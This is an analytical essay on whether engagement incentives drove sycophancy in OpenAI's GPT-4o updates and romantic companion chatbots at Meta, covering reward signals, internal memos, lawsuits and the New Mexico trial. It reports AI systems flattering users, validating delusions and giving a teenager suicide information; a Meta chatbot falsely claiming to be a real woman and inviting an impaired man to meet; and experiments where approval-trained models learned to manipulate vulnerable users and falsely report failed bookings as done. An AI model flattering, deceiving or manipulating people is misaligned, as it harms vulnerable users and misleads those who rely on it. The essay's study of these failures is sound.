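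OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as having "more balanced responses", but it was still flattering. After the HH episode, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day then used GG.

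GG is better evidence than HH that OpenAI tolerated flattery, because the company knew GG flattered users and kept it. But its reported reason was GG's ability in technical subjects, which helps sell a model to businesses and also makes it more useful. Nothing in the Times article suggests that OpenAI kept GG for the flattery.

The problem began before HH. In March, a month earlier, Altman and other leaders received a number of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

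### How a thumbs-up can favour flattery

In its post-mortem, OpenAI attributed HH's behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

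Suppose, in an invented example, that a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, or when thumbs ratings carry more than about 29% of the weight. At 25%, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.700 to 0.675, so training continues to discourage flattery.

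The flattering answer can also win without anyone increasing the weight on thumbs. Suppose engineers leave thumbs at 25% and add a third signal, for the use of up-to-date information, on which both answers score the same. They give it a weight of 25% by cutting the main signal from 75% to 50%. The third signal adds the same amount to both totals, so it can be left out of the comparison. Without it, the candid answer now scores 0.500 and the flattering one 0.525. The result depends on the ratio of the thumbs weight to the main signal's weight, and in this example the flattering answer wins once that ratio exceeds two-fifths.

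This may be why the accounts describe the cause slightly differently. The Times reports that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, while the post-mortem emphasises a combination of changes. Both could describe the same shift in the ratio. Neither account gives the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

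A firm can instruct paid raters to mark down flattery, as some leaked instructions do, but users can click thumbs up or down for whatever reason they like. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The statement describes thumbs data as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the post-mortem calls the thumbs reward signal an addition in the April update. The firm may have used the ratings in some other form before, which might help explain why GG also flattered people.

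### User approval and return rates

*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, in The Wall Street Journal, cites people involved in training who said that GPT-4o also learned from head-to-head comparisons. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. This suggests that users were rewarding something other than ability, which could have been flattery, clearer writing or a friendlier tone.

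Thumbs and head-to-head choices both measure approval of an answer. Return rates measure what people do afterwards. The evidence supports different claims about them.

| What OpenAI measured | What OpenAI used it for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Reward signal in training | OpenAI |
| Choices between two answers | Training GPT-4o | People involved in the training, in the Wall Street Journal |
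| Usage patterns | Comparing versions in A/B tests | OpenAI |
| Daily return to the chatbot | Choosing HH for release | Four employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Daily return to the chatbot | Reward signal in training | None in any of these accounts |

Reinforcement learning can give a model new habits, whereas managers choosing among a handful of finished candidates can only keep habits that training has already produced. The most likely reading of the evidence is that training on approval made HH more flattering, and that its good A/B results, including the return rate, then helped it get chosen over less flattering candidates despite the tone team's objections.

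The effects of selection can still add up over successive updates. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. If return rates influenced each choice, and engineers built each update on the version chosen before it, the model could have moved far towards whatever keeps people coming back. Neither account states whether engineers worked that way.

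A firm could also train directly on return rates. This would be difficult because a user who comes back on Tuesday may have read thirty answers on Monday, and the return does not show which of them prompted it. Engineers could get around this by training a reward model to predict from a conversation whether the user will return. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained on return rates.

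Some later coverage went further than the Times had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes to the Times the claim that OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates", and says the company turned a dial to drive return rates. The Times does use the image of a dial and reports that turning it increased usage, but it describes the harm as inadvertent and reports return rates only as a measure of success and a factor in choosing HH. To an engineer, "optimized" suggests training on the metric. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over advertising in 2026, also referred to reports that the firm optimised for daily users. A reader who saw the claim in several places might think it well established, but the versions trace back to a narrower claim.

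### Experiments on training for approval

The GPT-4o update is a single case with several causes mixed together. Experiments can separate these causes, and researchers were already running relevant experiments before the update.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined about 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people picked. The paper also tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The reward model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a plain truthful correction 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the error helpfully, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions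 the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Selecting answers that scored well on the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning.

How far training amplifies a slight preference among raters can be calculated. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its starting version, and the strength of the penalty is usually written β (beta). For a flattering and a candid answer to the same prompt, if training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

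odds of flattery after = odds of flattery before × e^(gap/β)

where the gap is how much more the flattering answer scores. Take the gap of 0.4 that results when 60 out of 100 raters prefer flattery, and a model that flatters 10% of the time, which is odds of 1:9. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55, and the model now flatters about 86% of the time. If β is 0.4, the multiplier is only 2.7 and the figure is 23%. The same raters can thus produce either an occasional lapse or a constant habit, depending on a setting that they never see.

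In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect for answers in general. They show that, near the start of training, a model comes to agree with the user more if the agreeing answers it already writes score higher on average than its other answers. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments. They propose correcting the reward with a penalty for agreement, which would keep the rest of what the model learned from human choices.

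The experiment closest to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024). They trained small open models on the approval of simulated users, played by another language model, in settings that included therapy-style chats, travel booking and questions about politics. The models learned harmful ways to win approval, such as encouraging a user's destructive habit or claiming that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect this behaviour.

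This last result is relevant to OpenAI's A/B tests, which averaged over all the users who tried a version. A model that seriously harms two users in a hundred and pleases the rest will look good on average. The experiment does not show that HH behaved this way, and simulated users may be easier to exploit, or easier to tell apart, than real people.

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction also has experimental support. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues trained models to advise simulated shoppers. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, training made them more satisfied but led them into worse purchases, because the models learned to misrepresent products as meeting their needs. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulation of what they would get, the models became more truthful. Real consequences can take months to appear, though, and a developer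 who simulates them has to rely on the simulation being accurate.

Together, the experiments make it quite likely that a thumbs signal with enough weight would increase flattery, though El and Zou's mixed results call for some caution. The experiments can't establish how much the signal contributed to HH's flattery. OpenAI could find out by training the April update again without the signal, but it reports no such test in either of its statements.

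### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

Evidence of harm had meanwhile been building up inside OpenAI. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people who used the chatbot daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, some colleagues thought the study too small and loosely designed, and the idea lapsed for months. The objection employees remembered was about the study's quality, though OpenAI could also have had a commercial reason, since a break reminder would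 presumably reduce use.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after the release and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

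The release of GPT-5 suggests that commercial pressure did not always lead OpenAI to choose what users liked best. The new model was less warm than GPT-4o. Platformer described a large backlash against the decision to cut off access to GPT-4o, and some users felt that they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

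The memo is the closest thing in the Times investigation to a written commercial motive. In it, the head of the product cited competition, complained about how users were responding to a safer model, and set a target for engagement. But the memo came six months after HH, so it could explain only what OpenAI did later, and the evidence for that is thinner. Also in October, Altman announced that the firm had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, though it had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

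These changes would be expected whether managers were acting on the memo or responding to the complaints that had been arriving since August. The Times does not report anyone at OpenAI saying that the 5% goal altered a model's training. Offering a choice of tone is also different from making every user's chatbot warmer. In early 2026, OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o altogether, despite pleas from the model's most devoted users.

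Code Orange was separate from the "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red to Fortune (2025) as a way to focus the company on improving its models amid stronger competition.

### The lawsuits

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Families, users and several states have since sued OpenAI. Many of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed its chatbot to flatter people in order to keep them talking. If that is true, the firm's internal records could show it, but the claim remains an allegation until a court receives them.

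Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical information about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

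OpenAI filed its defence that November, arguing that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said Raine had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported that the firm also blamed his misuse of the product. Even if a jury accepted all these arguments about what caused the death, they would not settle why OpenAI designed the chatbot as it did.

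The chat transcripts are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to one user, but they cannot show which reward signals engineers used or what managers hoped to gain. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted the transcripts selectively and that the firm had submitted them to the court under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

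HH cannot have contributed to Raine's death either. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates the death to the day Altman spoke at TED2025, and a podcast carried that talk on 15 April, nine days before OpenAI began releasing HH. The family's case therefore has to rest on earlier versions of GPT-4o. HH also fits Jacob Irwin's case poorly. Irwin's lawyers say that ChatGPT's flattery led him to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025. OpenAI had already withdrawn HH by then. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to mirror users' emotions, flatter them and ask follow-up questions that prolonged engagement.

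At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated the California cases so that one court could handle the questions they share. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, including Raine's. Coordination means that the cases have enough facts and legal questions in common, not that the judge found the allegations convincing. It also allows the lawyers to share the work of obtaining documents from OpenAI.

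By July the proceeding had grown to about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The judge had begun to plan litigation that could last for years. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the others. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. A related federal suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg is going ahead separately, after a judge declined in April 2026 to delay it for the state proceedings (Daily Journal,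 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state makes the strongest form of the claim about motive, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users in conversation "by any means, regardless of truth", because longer use brought more training data, more costly subscriptions and a higher market value. Its lawyers plead everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not know it at first hand.

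The sources they cite for flattery mostly concern its effects. A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures are striking, but they are consistent with accidental flattery. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed" towards disingenuous support and applies it to the model used by Raine, Brooks and others, although OpenAI was describing one update, which it withdrew within days.

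Florida's lawyers cite one real exhibit about money, a 2017 diary entry by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that jurors heard in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against the company. In it, Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B". The entry is good evidence that one founder wanted to be rich, but he wrote it five years before ChatGPT existed, so it doesn't show how OpenAI weighted its reward signals in 2025. The complaint's account of rushed safety testing concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 rather than the 2025 update. OpenAI allegedly cut months of testing to a week before that launch to beat Google.

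Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of increasing engagement and dependence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, so they should count as roughly one allegation. Counting Florida's suit, similar claims are now before nine state courts. To prove their claims about the model's design, the states or the families will need records that neither the Times nor OpenAI has published, such as the reward weights for GG and HH, the A/B results for the losing candidates, and the messages approving the launch.

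## Companion chatbots at Meta and xAI

The accounts of OpenAI's flattering update describe a metric and a choice between versions, but no written request for flattery. At Meta, by contrast, staff wrote a document saying that the company's chatbots could be romantic, even with children, and Meta has confirmed that the document is genuine. It is harder to establish why they wrote this.

Besides its general assistant, Meta offers companion chatbots, which play a character such as a friend, an older sister or a romantic partner. It introduced 28 in autumn 2023, many based on celebrities, and deleted them less than a year later. By 2025 its platforms carried thousands more, most of which users had made by customising a Meta template. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that most people have far fewer friends than they would like. In an April 2025 interview he said digital companions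 probably wouldn't replace human relationships.

### The content standards

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz on a Meta document entitled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both articles among the work that won the 2026 prize for beat reporting. The document was more than 200 pages long and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

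These standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They included sample dialogue showing what was acceptable in romantic role play with a minor. Meta offered its generative AI products to anyone aged 13 or over.

The standards also allowed a chatbot to recommend a useless treatment for advanced cancer, because no Meta policy required its information to be accurate. Despite a general ban on hate speech, it could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a scandal about a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. It could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice, or encourage people to break the law. The standards contained no restriction on a chatbot claiming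 to be a real person or proposing to meet a user.

The standards also permitted a racist paragraph, which seems unlikely to keep many people talking, so a general reluctance to restrict the chatbots may explain the romance rules as well. The standards described what Meta would tolerate, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Permitting flirtation does not by itself teach a model to flirt, but it can affect training because raters who follow the standards will not mark a flirtatious answer down. If users or another reward signal favour flirting, the raters' scores will not counteract it.

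After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted the firm's policies, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the revised document.

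A Meta representative gave Engadget a somewhat different explanation, describing the passages as hypotheticals rather than actual policy (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). Neither explanation accounts for how three departments approved the passages. It may have been an honest mistake, since people who sign off a 200-page document may not read every line. But messages that became public five months later make it hard to believe that nobody at Meta had intended the chatbots to engage in romance with under-18s.

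### Big sis Billie

The second Reuters article describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke some years earlier and was having bouts of confusion. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta itself had created. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out for the address on the evening of 25 March 2025, fell on the way to the train and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

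The transcript, which his family shared with Reuters, is only about a thousand words long and shows that the chatbot started the romance. Wongbandue's first message was the letter T, apparently a typing error. He never asked for romantic role play, and when the chatbot said it had feelings for him, he suggested that they meet first. Users' real preferences therefore don't explain this conversation well, at least at the start.

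Meta labelled the chatbot with a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, and with the letters "AI" in small type under the character's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the name had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters and found that they routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person. These chats show that the behaviour went beyond one user and one character, but Reuters gives no count of them, so they don't show how often it occurred. They also don't show whether the flirting came from training, the characters' system prompts or both.

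### Zuckerberg's complaint about boring chatbots

Current and former employees who had worked on designing and training Meta's chatbots told Reuters that the content rules reflected the firm's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them described meetings in 2024 between Zuckerberg and senior executives. They said he had scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment.

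This testimony comes from two anonymous people, and Reuters does not report whether either of them was in the room. If one heard the story from the other, their testimony would count as a single account. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions on the chatbots. In response, a spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for young people. The Journal's article provides some corroboration, but the two reports may share sources, since Horwitz used to work for the Journal.

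Even if the account is accurate, the word "boring" does not establish a commercial motive. A chief executive may want a livelier product out of pride in it or dislike of caution, though a livelier product will also hold people's attention. The two employees' testimony is therefore better evidence that Zuckerberg pushed for fewer restrictions than of why he did.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division who agreed to be named, told Reuters that economic incentives had led the AI industry to blur the line between human relationships and engagement with bots. She said the surest way to keep people using a bot is to exploit their wish for validation. Lee left shortly before Meta dissolved her division in late 2023, so she could explain the incentive but had no first-hand knowledge of the 2024 meetings.

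### The messages released in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that its social media feeds were addictive and that it failed to protect children from predatory adults. He added chatbots to the case late and, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), won access to Meta's chatbot records only at a hearing on 7 November 2025. Meta had objected that chatbots were outside the scope of the case and that it could not produce the records in the two months left for gathering evidence.

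Some of the messages became public on 26 January 2026. DZRH News carried the Reuters report on them under the title *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

| Date | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Objected to letting adults have romantic chatbots that play characters under 18 |
| In reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Agreed that staff should push to block these, because they sexualise minors |
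| February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teens, and to stop adults having romances with under-18 characters |
| 20 February 2024 | Writer of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults racier conversations |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use |
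| Date not reported | Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025 | Worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that |

The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. But the documents cited in the filing include no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He added that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit companions for younger users and romantic characters under 18 for adults.

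Stone has a point, because according to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha and Davis about the specific danger they raised. The claim that he blocked curbs fits the parental controls and the overall level of restriction, but not every safeguard the staff wanted.

Zuckerberg's reported direction to ban explicit conversations with "at least" younger teens also left room for romance that stopped short of explicit, and perhaps for more with older teens. The romance chatbots that employees mentioned in March would have been allowed under it, as would much of what the content standards permitted in 2025. Some of the standards' sample dialogue arguably went further than Zuckerberg had wanted. The reported messages don't show when staff wrote those passages or whether the February meeting led to them, so the connection remains an inference.

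The restrictions he reportedly supported also did not always hold. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025, more than a year after the meeting, that Meta's platforms included overtly sexualised underage characters and that chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of any age. Either Meta had not carried out the direction or its controls had failed. A chief executive's decision to loosen or tighten the rules is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves.

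The message about parental controls is only third-hand evidence of Zuckerberg's view. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The leaders may have reported his view accurately, but managers who want to end an argument have a reason to invoke the chief executive whatever he thinks. By Fairfield and Charman's standard, that makes the leaders' statement less informative. Meta did not address the 2024 decision in its reply to Engadget. A representative said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, that Meta had announced further controls in October 2025, and that it had now paused teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

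The messages are strongest as evidence of what Meta knew. Meta released the companions in early 2024, after its head of child safety policy had objected in writing that January. Together with the March exchange, this objection supports the claim that Meta intended romance with minors as a feature and went ahead despite knowing of related risks. At OpenAI, by contrast, it is disputed whether staff had even identified the flattery before launch.

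### The trial

The jury trial opened in Santa Fe on 2 February 2026. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified as an expert for the state and cited Meta's own tests. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the chatbots had violated the firm's content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is a maximum, so the average may have been much lower. The title of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) suggests that the figure concerns a product Meta had not launched. If so, the tests measured a candidate model and cannot show what teenagers encountered. If Meta held the product back because of the results, the testing may even have worked.

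The jury found against Meta on 24 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors sided with lawyers who argued that the firm put profits before safety, and concluded that Meta had knowingly harmed young people's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The legal question was narrower, because the state's claims in this phase concerned unfair practices, and above all whether Meta had accurately disclosed the risks of its platforms (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them, or would not have used it if properly informed.

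The $375 million penalty against Meta is the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Fortune (2026) compared it with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. At that rate, Meta takes in $375 million in about 16 hours.

The verdict does not appear to have depended on chatbots. Jurors heard evidence about them, but they had to decide what Meta had told young people about its platforms. In the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's lawyers summarise their main allegations as deceptive safety claims, harmful recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design, a list that does not include chatbots. A finding that Meta misled its users would also not explain why its chatbots flirted with them.

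### The judge's order on chatbots

A second phase, without a jury, took place in May 2026. On 6 August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, which brought the total to $942 million.

The judge found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. The finding followed months of evidence, but that evidence concerned social media rather than chatbots. In an internal presentation from May 2020, arrows led from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. Other evidence dealt with autoplay, endless scrolling and the public display of likes.

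The court made one short finding of fact about chatbots, that the harmful engagement extended to people who used them in a sexualised way. It relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots. The finding concerned misuse and its dangers, and the judge made no finding on why Meta had allowed romance.

He was nevertheless unimpressed by Meta's defence. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet claimed to be surprised that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected users to misuse the chatbots in harmful ways. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate or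 discuss such interactions with a minor.

The judge declined to order changes to autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because they affect how Meta presents other people's posts. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users publish. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford University, had told Reuters in 2025 that a platform that produces troubling material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it, though the law was still unsettled. That difference may explain why the judge was more willing to restrict chatbots, but he did not give it as a reason.

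The order may take a long time to have any effect. PBS reported that the order's safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta will appeal. The measures are due to last five years, but that period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The judge also excluded WhatsApp, which also offers Meta's AI assistant. Meta can only enforce the ban if it knows who is under 18. Biedscheid accepted that younger teenagers' ages are hard to verify because they rarely have identity documents, and that federal privacy law limits the data Meta can collect from children under 13.

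### Free expression or engagement

According to the meeting summary of 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should frame the "narrative" around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". If he was sincere, the looser rules may have come from his own beliefs, whether or not there was also commercial pressure.

Zuckerberg has used similar language about other products. In a deposition recorded in 2025, which the New Mexico jurors watched, lawyers asked why he had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that appeared to promote plastic surgery. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that he said he cared a lot about not cracking down on how people express themselves, that there was always pressure to "censor our services", and that he had not found the evidence of harm convincing. He is somewhat more likely to believe this reason because he gave it for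 two unrelated products. But he was by then defending his company in a lawsuit and had a strong incentive to present his decisions as principled.

In the same deposition, he conceded that Meta had once set goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on its platform, but said it had moved to other metrics "sometime during 2017". This confirms that engagement targets have guided Meta's decisions, though about six years before it released its first companion chatbots.

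Two details count against the principled explanation. The wish to "frame" a "narrative" suggests a concern with how the decision was presented, and the real reason may have been different. The refusal to give parents an off switch is stronger evidence, because someone committed to choice might be expected to let parents choose. The refusal makes more sense if Meta wanted teenagers to keep using the product, though there are other possible reasons, such as the cost of building the controls, a wish to launch quickly or a belief that the choice belonged to the teenagers.

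A rough calculation with assumed probabilities suggests that the evidence on Zuckerberg's main motive is closely balanced. It starts with even odds between belief and engagement. If the summary's language about choice had a probability of 0.6 under the belief motive and 0.3 under engagement, the odds become 2:1 in favour of belief. If his rejection of parental controls had a probability of 0.2 under belief and 0.4 under engagement, the odds return to 1:1. If the complaint about boring chatbots had a probability of 0.3 under belief and 0.5 under engagement, the odds end at 5:3 in favour of engagement, or about 63%. A reader who distrusts the two anonymous employees would stay at 50%.

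It is quite plausible that both motives mattered about equally, a case these estimates leave out. Fewer restrictions would have suited both Zuckerberg's stated principles and Meta's interest in engagement, so he may never have had to choose between them.

Meta's staff have sometimes put commercial reasons in writing. Another article in the series reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes covers scam advertisements. Under a February 2025 Meta document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost more than 0.15% of the firm's total revenue. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Reuters reported no commercial reason this explicit in the New Mexico chatbot messages.

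The state's lawyers would surely have wanted a message showing that executives weighed romance against revenue. The absence of one is some evidence that executives didn't do so in writing, but it is weak evidence because the state obtained the chatbot records late and had little time to search them.

Legal caution explains Meta's retreat better than a commitment to free expression or a desire for engagement. The firm removed the rules allowing its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children when a reporter asked about them. It announced stronger parental controls in October 2025, after a backlash in Congress, and paused teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026, about two weeks before the trial. Either motive may have shaped the original policy, but neither was strong enough to withstand publicity and a lawsuit.

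The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker than the evidence for the design choice. Meta's staff wrote rules that allowed romance with minors, other staff worked on chatbots for that purpose, and senior safety staff had objected to a closely related feature. The direct evidence that the pursuit of engagement led to those rules is testimony from unnamed employees. None of the published material includes an A/B test or usage figure showing that romantic chatbots kept people on Meta's platforms longer, or shows that executives had seen such a result.

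### Grok and the same question at xAI

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok, which has companion and sexual features of its own. The New Mexico case concerned Meta alone, so its evidence cannot show why xAI made those choices. Musk, like Zuckerberg, is a founder who objects publicly to censorship and also benefits when more people use his product, which makes the two explanations just as hard to separate.

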